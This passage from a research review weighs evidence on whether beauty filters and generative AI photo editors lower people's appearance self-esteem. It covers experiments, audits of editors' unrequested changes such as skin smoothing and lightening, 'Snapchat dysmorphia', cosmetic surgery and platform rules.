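The interviews also show how an altered look can come to seem attainable. Amber, who was 19, said plastic surgery was often just one step beyond a filter. Freya, 20, said editing her body in photos had made her want to change it in real life, and that this was why she started getting lip and cheek filler. These accounts are good evidence of what some people experience, but the workshops recruited people who already used editing apps. We can't tell from the accounts how common these experiences are, or whether the same people would have wanted fillers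 anyway.

### Studies of AI-generated pictures of oneself

Testing whether realism strengthens the effect would take far more people than testing whether there is an effect at all. Researchers would need four groups, who saw either an improved or an accurate picture of themselves, in either a lifelike or a crude rendering. The accurate pictures are necessary because a crude rendering may be unpleasant to look at even when it doesn't change the face. The result of interest is a difference between two differences. With n people in each group, its standard error is √(4/n) standard deviations, so 80% power requires:

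n = 4 × (2.8 / d)² ≈ 31.4 / d²

Suppose an improved picture lowers appearance self-esteem by 0.3 standard deviations when it is lifelike and by 0.1 when it is crude. To detect that difference of 0.2, the experiment would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all, whereas Niu's main comparison had 150.

The closest published experiment is much smaller, measured a different outcome and did not have participants upload photos of their faces. In *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, Guan (2026) recruited Chinese-speaking adults online and randomly assigned them to different tasks. One group of 80 wrote 80 to 150 words about their character, values, interests or plans. ChatGPT turned each description into a picture, and the participant looked at it for a minute. Another 84 people did the same with a description of a fictional person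 or neutral subject, and 82 looked at a ready-made AI picture.

Guan measured self-concept clarity, which is how clear, consistent and stable people's beliefs about themselves are. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw a picture of themselves scored 0.19 points higher afterwards than those who had generated a picture of something else, and 0.24 higher than those who had looked at the ready-made picture. Both differences were about 0.23 two to three days later. The effects were small (d of about 0.21 to 0.27) but outlasted the session, and few of the filter experiments checked whether theirs did. The people who saw a picture of themselves also did not report significantly more discomfort than the others.

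Some of the benefit may come from the writing. A fourth group, of 82 people, wrote about themselves but saw no picture. Their average score rose by 0.07 points, compared with 0.19 in the group that wrote and saw a picture. The difference of 0.12 is small enough to be due to chance.

The results offer some support for the idea that people benefit from a picture they accept as themselves. Seeing the picture led people to reflect on themselves, and this reflection was associated with greater clarity. The link between picture and reflection was stronger in people who felt that the picture represented them. But they rated how well it represented them after seeing it, so those who had found the task rewarding may have given more generous ratings. They were also judging whether the picture matched their description of themselves, not their facial features. Guan measured self-esteem only before the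 task, to adjust for it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pictures changed it.

Other research on AI-generated self-images has different aims. Tóth, Kellerwessel and Ujhelyi (2025), in *Exploring the potential of AI-assisted self-representations in identity-focused art therapy*, studied images that people generated from text to express inner experiences. *Motivational and psychological variables related to unethical uses of artificial intelligence* examines which motives and traits are associated with using AI to alter or fabricate pictures of oneself, rather than how people feel afterwards.

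*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* (López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García, 2026) reports a survey of 302 Mexican children aged 6 to 12. Those with more exposure to "generative AI" were less satisfied with their bodies (r = −0.42), a stronger association than most surveys of adults have found. But a child qualified for the study by using image filters, avatar makers or AI face editing every week, and the exposure score combined use of all these tools. The result could therefore come entirely from ordinary beauty filters, as could the Indian survey results on "AI beauty filters".

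The Mexican survey has other problems. The researchers measured everything only once and did not record the children's total screen time, so heavy users of these apps may simply have spent more time on screens overall. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the level of exposure accounts for 9% of the variation in satisfaction, but the averages and standard deviations it gives for children with low, medium and high exposure imply about 17%, a gap too large to be explained by rounding.

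### AI pictures of other people

Research on AI pictures of strangers is further along. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 550 Americans rate the attractiveness of generated faces and photographs of real people from 1 to 7. People rated the faces from each of the 23 image generators in the comparison 0.34 to 2.06 points higher than the photographs, even though the prompts had not mentioned looks.

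Alvero and colleagues then tested whether such faces change how people judge others. In a simulated hiring task, 570 Americans assessed candidates paired with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. Those who saw the AI faces later rated a set of real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable. The retouched photographs had no such effect.

This is the most suggestive evidence that generated faces can set a more powerful standard than retouched ones. However, the researchers picked AI faces that people rated as highly attractive, so the effect may come from beauty rather than realism. Participants were also judging job candidates. A stranger's face can only be a standard for comparison, but people may accept an improved picture of themselves as their own face, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to self-esteem.

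Another experiment suggests that making the alteration obvious helps. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026) tested posts that pair an idealised picture with an unedited one. As the title indicates, women who saw them appreciated their own bodies more afterwards. People who use a generative editor also have both versions, since they keep the photo they uploaded. But when the pictures show someone else, the unedited one may reassure viewers that other people have flaws too. Seeing one's own unedited photo next to an improved version doesn't offer that reassurance, and it invites the comparison that is supposed to cause the harm.

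## Who chooses the edit

Premise 5 is that choosing an edit yourself doesn't make it harmless. The best evidence is the Chinese panel study, in which women chose their own edits and still tended to be less satisfied with their bodies after editing more than usual. No experiment appears to have compared a chosen edit with the same edit imposed on someone. People who use a generative editor decide what to ask for, but a short instruction leaves much of the edit to the model, which sometimes makes changes nobody asked for.

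### Four decisions in one edit

Altering a picture of someone involves four decisions: whether to edit it, which feature to change, in what direction, and by how much. A different person may make each one, or no person at all.

| Type of alteration | Whether to edit | Which feature | What direction | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retouching by hand | User | User | User | User |
| Preset beauty filter | User | Filter's designer | Filter's designer | Designer, or user if there is a slider |
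| Default-on camera effect | Company, unless the user switches it off | Company | Company | Company |
| Written instruction to a generative editor | User | User, if the instruction names one | User, if the instruction gives one | Mostly the model |
| Unrequested alteration | Model | Model | Model | Model |

("Model" here means that the outcome depends on how developers trained it and not on anything the user wrote.)

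When users give written instructions, how much they decide depends on the wording. Someone who types "make my nose slightly narrower" makes all four decisions, although the model still has to interpret "slightly". Someone who types "make me look better" leaves all but the first to the model.

People can refuse a default-on effect only if they know about it and can switch it off. The University of Sydney's *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* recounts two cases. In 2018 new iPhones smoothed users' skin through a feature called Smart HDR, which Apple later described as a bug and reversed. In 2021 some TikTok users on Android discovered that the app had applied a beauty filter to their posts without their permission. YouTube has also used AI to alter creators' videos without telling them, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without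 Their Consent* (2025). Those edits could make skin look smoother or more textured, so they weren't simply a beauty filter.

Niu's tablet experiment is a fair approximation of a filter that is on by default. The women hadn't asked for a filter and thought they were judging the camera, yet they briefly felt better about their looks. So an edit nobody requested isn't always harmful, at least in the first few minutes.

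### Why a chosen edit might be harmless

People who choose an edit know the picture isn't accurate, so they can allow for that when they next look in a mirror. They can also pick a change they like, reject the result if it makes them uneasy, and stop whenever they want. The psychologist Tara Well told Marie Claire that traditional filters involve "a degree of choice and awareness", and that automatic enhancements blur this.

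However, a user may know about a default-on effect without having chosen it, or may choose a haircut without noticing that the editor has also smoothed their skin. If awareness is what protects people, a clear notice would help as much as a choice. But awareness may not protect them much, since participants in the slimming-filter experiment knew they were using a filter and still compared themselves with the result.

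Two of the experiments already described let women decide what to change, and their results differ. Women in Toronto felt no less attractive after retouching a selfie than after posting one untouched, but confident women in the third make-up mirror experiment felt further from their ideal even when they had picked the colours themselves.

### How choice could make the effect worse

An editor that takes instructions lets people change whatever they like least about themselves, whereas a preset filter changes many parts of the face a little. If a woman who dislikes her chin asks an editor to change only the chin, the edited picture differs from the original mainly there, and comparing the two draws her attention to the feature she already disliked. If filters do harm through social self-comparison, a targeted edit like this should hurt more than a general improvement.

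She can also repeat the request. A filter's slider has an end, but she can ask for a slimmer face as often as she likes. If each request takes 5% off the width, four requests take off almost a fifth:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

The loss of likeness limits this somewhat. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, had six generative editors each make series of four edits to photographs of celebrities. For most of the editors, a face-recognition score for likeness averaged 22 to 33% lower across the four edits than for the original photograph. The instructions concerned hair, hats, glasses and which way the person was facing, so deliberately reshaping the face would presumably reduce likeness more. But users can avoid the build-up of errors by going back to the original photo and asking for one larger change.

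When people choose for themselves whether to edit, it may also be that those who edit most are the ones editing harms most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each edited picture does three times as much harm to someone who already dislikes their looks as to someone who doesn't, and that the first person makes five times as many. If the effects add up, the first person suffers fifteen times as much harm in total. The Chinese panel found only mixed evidence that dissatisfied women go on to edit more.

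### Whose ideal the picture follows

Users may also be choosing less than they think, because the model supplies whatever the instruction leaves out. Image generators, which make pictures from text alone, give a rough idea of models' default looks. University of Toronto researchers had Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion make 300 pictures of athletes and non-athletes (*study asks AI to generate male and female body images*). Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026) report in *How AI’s distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* that every female image showed a young person and 87.5% showed a thin one. Of the male images, 68.4% were lean and 54.2% muscular.

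University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* describes 120 pictures generated from prompts, some as neutral as "a full-body portrait photo image of a female". Over 90% of the pictures showed clear skin, neat and shiny hair and symmetrical features, and none showed a woman over 40. The researchers coded what was in the pictures and didn't measure how anyone felt after seeing them.

Newer generators haven't clearly moved away from this ideal. Alvero and colleagues found that automated attractiveness scores for later OpenAI and Midjourney releases were closer to those for real photographs, but human raters mostly disagreed. On a seven-point scale, raters scored Midjourney's faces 0.97 points above photographs for version 6 and 1.62 points above for version 8, while the gap for OpenAI's faces shrank only from 2.06 to 1.81. Alvero and colleagues had expected generated faces to be attractive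 partly because developers tune these models towards pictures that users like. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found lighter skin tones in 86.5% of 5,984 generated images, and raters put 74% in a younger age group. That study built its prompts around ideas of beauty, so its figures don't show what a neutral request would produce.

All this is indirect evidence about editors, which start from the user's photo and generate much less from scratch. Editors' training data is more relevant. *Unlocking the Potential of Image Editing via Concept Scaling and Dense Supervision* (2026) lists "small face", "slim nose", "cheekbone reduction" and "skin whitening" among its edits, but also tanning. *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026) used AI agents to write training instructions, and one agent worked only on "human beautification", with smoother skin and brighter eyes as examples. That agent also had to avoid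 unrealistic changes that distort a person's identity or face shape. Such training helps explain what an editor does when someone asks to look better, but it doesn't show that editors beautify people who ask for something else.

Software can also suggest which feature needs fixing. In *Apparently, AI photo editors think people shouldn’t have veiny hands*, Grigonis objects to Evoto, an editor that offers to correct veins and gummy smiles. In the Marie Claire article, the journalist Kish Lal describes asking the chatbot Claude to analyse her appearance. It suggested neater eyebrows. She had always loved her bushy ones, but she chose to book an appointment to have them threaded the next day.

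### Changes nobody asked for

The same Marie Claire article, published in July 2026, begins with an AI platform altering the writer's face without being asked to. Her boyfriend had uploaded a photo of her and asked the platform to add a dalmatian. It added the dog, but also gave her straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. She noticed the changes to her face before she saw the dog, while her boyfriend hadn't noticed them. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed platform, so it can't show how often AI editors make unrequested changes.

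Researchers have begun to audit editors more systematically, but each audit covers only part of the question. Ilyosbekov's cosmetic-surgery test is the closest to the anecdote. Ilyosbekov names generic beautification as the main failure, with smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes. Every request included instructions not to apply a beauty filter, smooth the skin or remove wrinkles. The editor that smoothed the forehead during the jaw edit did so despite these instructions. Across all the editors, the median colour change was 6.6 units in the area they were supposed to edit and 3.1 in the part of the upper face they were supposed to leave alone. The editors therefore changed too much, but a colour difference doesn't measure whether the change was flattering, and Ilyosbekov doesn't report how many faces were beautified.

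Nair and colleagues did count unrequested changes in an evaluation of about a million images, and they report an average of 25 for every 100 instructions. One editor, Flux-Dev, made far more than the others, which averaged between 14 and 28. All the editors made more of these changes to men than to women, especially men with dark skin, and most made more to older faces. But the evaluation tracked only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so an editor could have slimmed every face without adding to the count. An AI model did the counting, and its labels matched those of human annotators only about 80% of the time.

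There is evidence that AI photo editors tend to lighten skin. Seo and colleagues found that editors lightened 72 to 75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% of portraits of White people. Human raters saw the same racial pattern but a weaker shift. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the lightest, they gave the three editors averages of about 3.2, while the AI raters gave the same pictures 3.5 to 3.6. On average, raters did not see the edited people as clearly younger, but a few prompts asked for ageing, which could hide a shift towards youth. The prompts asked for edits such as presenting the person as a senior executive or a cleaner, which invite stereotypes more than a neutral edit such as adding a dog.

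Together, the audits indicate that current editors probably smooth skin without being asked and that some probably lighten it. No audit measured whether editors slim faces or bodies unasked, which is the change that most resembles the filters in the psychological research.

Premise 5 is irrelevant when the editor makes a change the user didn't request, because the user made no choice. The effect probably depends on whether the user notices the change. Users who don't notice may think the picture is accurate and enjoy it, or come to expect that face in the mirror. Someone who notices that their teeth have been whitened can take it as a criticism of their real teeth. No study appears to have measured either reaction.

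### What users can do about it

Users can stop editing, ask for changes unrelated to beauty, and learn with practice to get what they want. In the survey of AR filter users, only filtering to present an ideal self was associated with lower self-acceptance, so the purpose of an edit may matter more than the number of edits.

*I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of what people ask AI photo editors to do. Twelve adults in Australia brought personal photos that were about one, five and ten years old and made 133 requests to a generative editor. The most common aim was to strengthen the mood of the picture (29 requests), followed by making its story clearer (25). Adjusting someone's appearance, including clothes and hair, came third with 22 requests, or about 17%.

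Most participants didn't want the editor to change faces. One said that seeing an edited face was like "looking at another person". On a scale where 3 meant as realistic as the original, edits to faces averaged 2.8 and edits to the surroundings averaged 4.2. People who reject an altered face as someone else's are unlikely to adopt it as a standard for their own.

Wu and colleagues were studying memory, and they asked participants whether they wanted to change a photo to reflect how they had felt or what they remembered. Someone editing a selfie for a dating profile would have other priorities, so the study doesn't show that only a sixth of all AI photo edits are about looks. The researchers also didn't measure self-esteem.

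In the study, Asian participants disliked it when the editor replaced their smiles with broad, white-toothed ones. Users also learned from the editor's repeated failures. Five of the 12 wrote more detailed instructions or told it to leave the rest of the photo unchanged, and four tested it with small changes first.

Ilyosbekov's results show that careful wording helps only up to a point. Pasting the edited area back onto the original photo worked much better, reducing the median change in the protected part of the face from 3.1 units to 0.04, but few people will do this by hand. People with darker skin would also have to write more to keep their own features, and might get a worse edit. When Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin tone and features to each instruction, one editor's score for changing the person's apparent race fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale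 for Black portraits and by 0.06 for White ones, but the editor carried out the requested edits less well.

### How to test whether choice matters

Experiments that assign a filter can't settle premise 5, because nobody in them chooses. They also average over people who would never use the filter. Suppose 30% of people would ask an editor for a slimmer face, and that seeing one lowers appearance self-esteem by 0.4 standard deviations in those people but raises it by 0.1 in everyone else. The average effect is:

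0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.05

An experiment would show almost no average effect, even though the edit hurts everyone who would choose it. If the two effects were swapped, the average would be −0.25, and the experiment would show harm even though the edit hurts nobody who would choose it.

Political scientists have the same problem when they study news and campaign messages, which people normally pick for themselves. *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?* found that random assignment hid differences between people who would have selected different messages. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, recommend keeping the randomised groups and adding one in which people choose. If 30% of the choice group in a photo-editing study pick the slimmed picture, any difference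 between the whole choice group and a group that only sees unaltered pictures should come from those 30%. A difference of −0.12 would then mean an effect of −0.12 / 0.3 = −0.4 on the people who chose the edit. This assumes that people who turn the edit down feel the same as if nobody had offered it.

Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2014), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, go a step further and ask everyone what they would prefer before assigning them to a group. A trial of this kind could work as follows:

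1. About 1,300 adults upload a photo and write down the change they would most like to see. They also say whether they would rather look at the edited picture or the original.
2. Chance puts a third of them in a group that gets whichever picture they prefer. Another third get their edited picture regardless, and the rest get the original.
3. Everyone rates their appearance self-esteem straight away, after looking in a mirror, and again a week later.

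If 40% of people prefer the edited picture, each group contains about 173 of them, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Premise 5 would hold if, among these people, those who chose the edit felt worse than those who got the original. Comparing those who chose the edit with those who were randomly assigned it would show whether choosing matters, since both groups wanted the edited picture and saw the change they had asked for. Results from people who preferred the original but got the edit would show the effect of an unwanted alteration.

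In this design, people who wanted the edited picture but got the original may be disappointed, which would lower their scores and make the edit look less harmful than it is. The researchers would also need to check the pictures for changes nobody requested.

### Five requests

Someone who asks an editor to remove a spot makes almost every decision about the edit, and their face will probably look like the edited picture within a week. If the editor removes only the spot, it seems unlikely to do much harm. But *BeautyGRPO* (2026), which presents a specialised retouching method, reports that general editors such as Google's Nano Banana tend to overdo retouching and mistake moles for defects. An editor that removes a mole along with the spot has treated a permanent feature as a flaw.

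A user who previews a haircut chooses what to change and how, and a hairdresser can then reproduce it. But the editor may also change things the user didn't ask for. In the evaluation by Nair and colleagues, five of the six editors averaged between 15 and 32 unrequested changes per 100 instructions about hair, and several straightened people's hair or turned it brown when the instruction was for a bob. If the editor also smooths the skin, the user may think the haircut made them look better and be disappointed at the salon. Ilyosbekov notes a more serious version of this in cosmetic surgery, where an idealised preview can create expectations that no operation could meet.

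Filter research covers the request "Make me thinner" better than any other. The user chooses to edit and sets the direction, but the model determines how much to take off and where. The user's aim is to idealise, the result resembles that of a slimming filter, and the women in the Chinese panel also edited by choice. Premise 5 is therefore more likely to be true of this request than of any other.

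The woman whose photo had a dog added didn't choose any of the changes to her face, and she hadn't written the request. She is more like a study participant who is randomly assigned a filter, except that an experimenter knows what the filter does. She could see that something had changed. A user who missed the change, as her boyfriend did, would have kept the picture as an ordinary photo with a dog in it.

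Someone with an eating disorder who asks to look thinner may make the same decisions as any other user, but the illness influences what they want. Choices are usually respected because people are good judges of what suits them, and that reason is much weaker here. Being able to repeat a request is also more dangerous if no picture ever looks thin enough to the user. The filter experiments mostly recruited students and other volunteers from the general public, so they are a poor guide to how strongly a patient would react. An editor that receives only a photo and the words "make me thinner" usually cannot tell whether the user has an eating disorder, although a long run of such requests might be a warning sign.

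## When a lower score amounts to harm

Premise 6 is that the effect is large or lasting enough to count as harm. This is most plausible for people who keep editing their pictures, because their satisfaction with their looks may stay lower for as long as the habit lasts. Research hasn't shown that editing one's pictures causes a psychiatric disorder, and studies of editing and cosmetic surgery mostly measure attitudes toward surgery rather than whether people have it.

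### Brief dips and lasting falls

Feeling a little worse about one's looks for ten minutes is unpleasant, but few people would call it harm. Reports on the slimming-filter experiment tend to make the result sound more serious. PsyPost describes "heightened body dysmorphic thoughts" in people who used the filter, and Reynolds calls filtered selfies "more damaging" than filtered photos of others. But this experiment, like the other filter experiments, didn't follow up with participants the next day.

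Brief dips could still add up. Someone who edits a selfie every day and feels worse for an hour afterwards spends about a sixteenth of their waking life feeling worse. Whether that is harm depends on how much worse they feel, what they get out of editing, and whether the dip shrinks as they get used to the pictures. A single-session study can't measure the last of these.

A lasting fall in self-esteem would clearly be harm, but the best long-term evidence, from the Chinese panel and from Ma and colleagues, is about body satisfaction and appearance anxiety.

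### Snapchat dysmorphia

The claim that filters cause a disorder spread in 2018 with the term "Snapchat dysmorphia". The term refers to people who want cosmetic procedures to look like their own altered selfies, and it is not a recognised diagnosis. Mancin, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Snapchat Dysmorphia, Body Dysmorphic Disorder Symptoms, and Body Trust*, credit the plastic surgeon Tijion Esho with first describing it.

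The idea first rested on clinicians' accounts of their patients. Neelam Vashi, a dermatologist who co-wrote a 2018 article that helped spread the term, describes such patients in Boston University's *Social Media–Filtered Pics Can Be Hazardous to Your Health*. Some brought in filtered photos and asked for a different face shape or brighter teeth. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the article cited a finding that 55% of plastic surgeons had seen patients who wanted to look better in selfies. Mancin and colleagues cite 75%, from a 2021 survey of American facial plastic surgeons.

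These percentages count surgeons, not patients. A surgeon who sees 200 patients a year has to meet only one who mentions selfies to be included. If p is the share of patients who do, and it is the same for every surgeon, then:

share of surgeons with at least one such patient = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

By this calculation, 55% of surgeons would see at least one patient who mentioned selfies if 0.4% of patients did so, and 75% would if 0.7% did. So most surgeons could truthfully report such patients even if fewer than one patient in a hundred mentioned selfies. Wanting to look better in selfies also differs from wanting to look like a filtered selfie.

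Clinicians also see an unrepresentative group of people. Body dysmorphic disorder affects up to 2.4% of the population, according to Boston University, but 20% of people in cosmetic and dermatology settings, according to a meta-analysis cited by Mancin and colleagues. Many of these patients would presumably have the disorder even without filters. Hilary Weingarden, a clinical psychologist, told Psychiatric News that patients who would once have constantly checked a mirror now take selfie after selfie and alter them with filters. In severe cases, such rituals often take three to eight hours a day. In her account, filters give patients a new way to act on an existing obsession and may reinforce it, which would be harmful even if filters never caused the disorder.

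Mancin and colleagues turned the idea into a questionnaire and gave it to 163 women, averaging 44 years old, who were seeking treatment at Italian aesthetic clinics. The women reported how often they edited photos, whether they wanted to look like the edited versions, and whether social media made them want procedures. Their scores correlated strongly (0.53) with symptoms of body dysmorphic disorder.

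Much of the correlation between the questionnaire score and symptoms may come from overlap between the questions. Women with more symptoms are likely to want procedures, and the questionnaire asks about wanting them. Symptoms correlated much more weakly with two simpler measures of behaviour, the number of editing apps a woman used (0.21) and the number of selfies she shared each week (0.17). The women's reasons for seeking treatment, the type of procedure they wanted and whether they had had one before together explained 44% of the variation in symptoms. Adding the questionnaire score and the two behaviour measures raised this to 47%.

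Mancin and colleagues conclude that the influence of Snapchat dysmorphia may be marginal. But they had already adjusted for reasons for treatment that included wanting to "look more like I do in filtered or edited images". This removed part of what they were trying to measure, so 3% may be an underestimate. The women also answered all the questions at one time, so the study doesn't show whether the symptoms or the editing came first.

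### Passing a clinical cut-off

Many questionnaires have a clinical cut-off, a score beyond which a person may have a disorder. Suppose 18% of the people in a survey of filter users pass the cut-off for body dysmorphic disorder. It would be easy to report that filters have given almost a fifth of users a disorder, but a questionnaire can only suggest who needs a proper assessment. If 2.4% of people have the disorder, and the questionnaire catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 16% of everyone else, then:

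0.024 × 0.90 + 0.976 × 0.16 ≈ 0.18

The survey would produce the 18% figure, but only about one in eight of the people it flagged would have the disorder. (The error rates are invented, and a better questionnaire would have lower ones.) Even if all of them had it, we would need to know how many people who don't use filters pass the cut-off, and whether the users' symptoms began before they started using filters.

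Distinguishing between types of filter only partly helps to show whether filters cause dissatisfaction. In the San Diego survey, only the use of appearance-improving filters was associated with dissatisfaction, but people preoccupied with a supposed flaw may prefer a filter that hides it.

The same problem arises with muscle dysmorphia, an obsessive preoccupation with being muscular. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that among 912 young Canadians, frequent filter users had more symptoms of it. The researchers recruited participants through Instagram and Snapchat advertisements, and the analysis covered only about a third of the original sample, according to PsyPost. All the data came from one wave of the survey, so they can't show whether the filter use or the symptoms came first. Popular filters mostly change faces, so it isn't obvious how they would make someone want bigger muscles. A general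 preoccupation with looks could explain both the filter use and the symptoms.

### How a small average effect could matter

A filter or editor with a small average effect could still do serious harm to a minority. Suppose questionnaire scores follow a bell curve and 5% of people are past the cut-off, which is then 1.645 standard deviations from the average. If everyone's score worsens by 0.1 standard deviations, half the size of what Cohen called a small effect, the cut-off is only 1.545 standard deviations from the new average, and about 6.1% of people are past it. Among a million users, that would put about 11,000 more people past the cut-off.

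The result depends on how the change is spread across people:

| Change in scores | Share of people past the cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Everyone gets worse by 0.1 standard deviations | 6.1% |
| A random tenth get worse by 1 standard deviation, and nobody else changes | 7.1% |
| Everyone improves by 0.34 standard deviations | 2.4% |

The second and third rows have the same average change, but almost twice as many extra people pass the cut-off in the third. If the effect fell only on people who were already very happy with their looks, it might push nobody past the cut-off. The example also assumes that scores follow the bell curve even at the extremes and that the cut-off identifies people who are unwell.

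Above all, it assumes that the change lasts. If scores got worse for one waking hour in sixteen, the share of people past the cut-off would be higher by an average of only 0.07 percentage points over the day, and the extra people would be having a bad hour rather than developing a disorder. The 0.34 in the last row of the table is the rise in appearance self-esteem that Niu found after students looked at themselves through a beauty filter for 15 seconds. Treating that rise as lasting would imply that beauty filters could halve the number of people with very low appearance self-esteem. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, and a brief drop calls for the same caution.

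### Cosmetic surgery

Bugeja and colleagues also asked the Australian women in their survey about cosmetic surgery. The women rated 15 statements from 1 to 7, for a total of 15 to 105. After adjustment for self-esteem, women who often edited their selfies averaged 73.2, those who edited less often 62.7, and those who never edited 54.6. The gap between women who edited often and those who never did is about 0.9 standard deviations. The link between editing and these scores remained clear after the adjustment, unlike the link between editing and satisfaction with appearance.

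Per statement, women who often edited averaged about 4.9, slightly toward agreement, and women who never did averaged about 3.6, slightly toward disagreement. Some statements are about having considered surgery oneself, but others are general opinions, such as that surgery is good because it can help people feel better about themselves. People who are relaxed about changing their looks on a screen may also be relaxed about changing them in a clinic, even if the editing didn't make them so. The scale also doesn't distinguish surgery from less invasive procedures. Bugeja and colleagues warn that accepting surgery doesn't mean a woman will have it.

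They also cite a 2022 study by Wang and others in which adolescents who edited their selfies were more likely to consider cosmetic surgery later, apparently because they were less satisfied with their faces. That is better evidence about which came first. Some participants also told the University of Newcastle researchers that editing had made them want procedures, which fits this finding, but considering surgery is very different from having it.

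An operation isn't necessarily harmful either, since some patients are glad they had one. The case for harm is stronger when the patient has body dysmorphic disorder. *Chasing Digital Perfection in a Filtered World*, an article for dermatologists, reports that 75% of these patients remain unsatisfied after procedures and that 16% report worse symptoms. The outcome seems to vary with severity. Bugeja and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which mild to moderate symptoms eased after surgery but worsened in a subset of patients, and many patients sought further procedures. Mancin and colleagues also note that patients with milder symptoms, a specific concern and realistic expectations may benefit.

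The 2018 article on Snapchat dysmorphia recommends cognitive behavioural therapy instead of surgery for patients with body dysmorphic disorder. An edited picture could therefore harm someone with the disorder by leading them to seek surgery instead of therapy, even if the picture played no part in causing the disorder.

### AI previews of an operation

People can now use AI to preview the result of an operation before they meet a surgeon. Balagam (2026), in *Is Your AI Nose Job Setting You Up For Disappointment?*, consulted three plastic surgeons about these previews. One objection is that consumer filters apply "a generic, idealized nose" without any information about the patient's bones. A generative editor that works from a photo also lacks this information, and it may smooth skin that the operation wouldn't touch.

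That is a good reason to distrust the pictures, but it doesn't show how many patients bring them to consultations, or whether those patients end up less satisfied than others. Previews might even prevent some operations, because a person who sees themselves with a smaller nose may decide they prefer the one they have. Clinics could test this by recording which patients bring an AI preview and asking all patients, including those who decided against surgery, how satisfied they are several months later. They would need to account for patients' expectations and symptoms, because people who make previews may already have been more worried about their looks.

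### What people gain from altered pictures

Some of the benefits of editing come from how other people react. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 faces, with and without a beauty filter. Nobody saw both versions of a face or knew that half the photographs were filtered. The filter typically raised a face's attractiveness rating by one point on a seven-point scale, and it lowered no face's rating. Faces with lower unfiltered ratings gained the most. People also thought the filtered faces looked more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy.

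Heavier editing can worsen some of the social impressions a person makes. McGill University's *Posting digitally enhanced photos of yourself could have a social cost* (2025) describes a study in which 76 students rated photographs of 60 women that researchers had filtered to different degrees. Moderately edited photos were rated most attractive, while the most and least edited photos scored about the same. The students imagined that women in more heavily edited photos had bigger social circles but would be worse friends and less enjoyable company.

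The researchers also labelled a random half of the photos "edited", whether or not they were. The label lowered ratings for friendship and company but not for attractiveness. This may help explain why Gulati and colleagues found that filters made people look more trustworthy, since they did not tell raters that anyone had used a filter. A user might therefore benefit from a light edit that nobody notices but lose some goodwill if the edit is obvious.

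Neither study measured how the people in the photographs felt. Someone who gets more compliments on a filtered photo might feel better, or might take the compliments as a sign that their real face isn't good enough.

Other benefits don't depend on looking more attractive. *Filters and audiences* cites research suggesting that filters can be fun and let people explore their identity, and *Augmenting Self Presentation* suggests that AR filters can act as "social lubricants". One girl quoted in the University of South Wales' *How beauty filters like TikTok’s ‘bold glamour’ affect tweens using social media* liked filters because they hid her birthmark. She may have been glad not to think about it for a while, or the filter may have confirmed to her that it was something to hide.

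### Who may be more vulnerable

A group is more vulnerable if the same edit harms its members more than other people. Much of the evidence instead shows, for example, that the group has more symptoms or uses filters more. In the Canadian study, boys and men who used filters had a stronger drive to become muscular than girls and women did, but boys may want more muscle whether or not they use filters. Suppose boys score 3.3 on this drive if they filter often and 3.0 if they don't, while girls score 2.3 and 2.0. The boys who filter have the highest scores, but filtering makes the same 0.3-point difference in both groups.

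Girls may be at greater risk because of how they use filters. In the research described by the University of South Wales, tween boys said they used filters to make people laugh, while girls used them to match beauty ideals and get likes. The survey of AR filter users linked only this kind of idealising use to lower self-acceptance. But the tweens were explaining why people use filters, which doesn't show that the girls felt worse as a result.

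*Chasing Digital Perfection in a Filtered World* describes adolescents as especially vulnerable because they are still forming their identity. This is plausible, but the main filter experiments recruited university students and older adults, so they can't show whether a filter affects a 14-year-old more than a 24-year-old.

In the make-up mirror experiments, the altered face had a worse effect on women who already liked their looks, though people with low self-esteem might seem more at risk. Soman and colleagues suggest that people may be safer if the picture closely resembles them, doesn't idealise them, or serves a practical goal, but the studies they reviewed did not consistently measure how much any of these helps.

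The concern is best supported for people who already have body dysmorphic disorder, because clinicians have described how filters become part of their rituals, and cosmetic procedures often leave them dissatisfied. Even for them, the evidence is mostly clinical observation. Researchers could randomly offer some patients help to stop editing their selfies, alongside their usual treatment, and see whether their symptoms improve more than those of patients who get only the usual treatment. It would be hard to justify giving patients a slimming filter to see whether they get worse.

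## How the evidence has been used in rules for filters and AI editors

Regulators and companies have restricted beauty filters without proof that they cause lasting harm. The most detailed restriction is part of a settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached with American states in August 2026. It stops teenagers from using filters that make a face look surgically altered, but it may not cover generative editors that make the same change. No court has ruled on the science behind the restriction.

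### The argument inside Meta

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, temporarily banned filters that imitated cosmetic surgery, and its leaders then debated whether to make the ban permanent. The states later alleged, according to *In re*, a court order published by FindLaw, that one person who wanted to extend the ban noted that the outside experts Meta had consulted were "nearly unanimous on the harm". The Washington State Attorney General says the 21 experts found that such filters "can have severe impacts".

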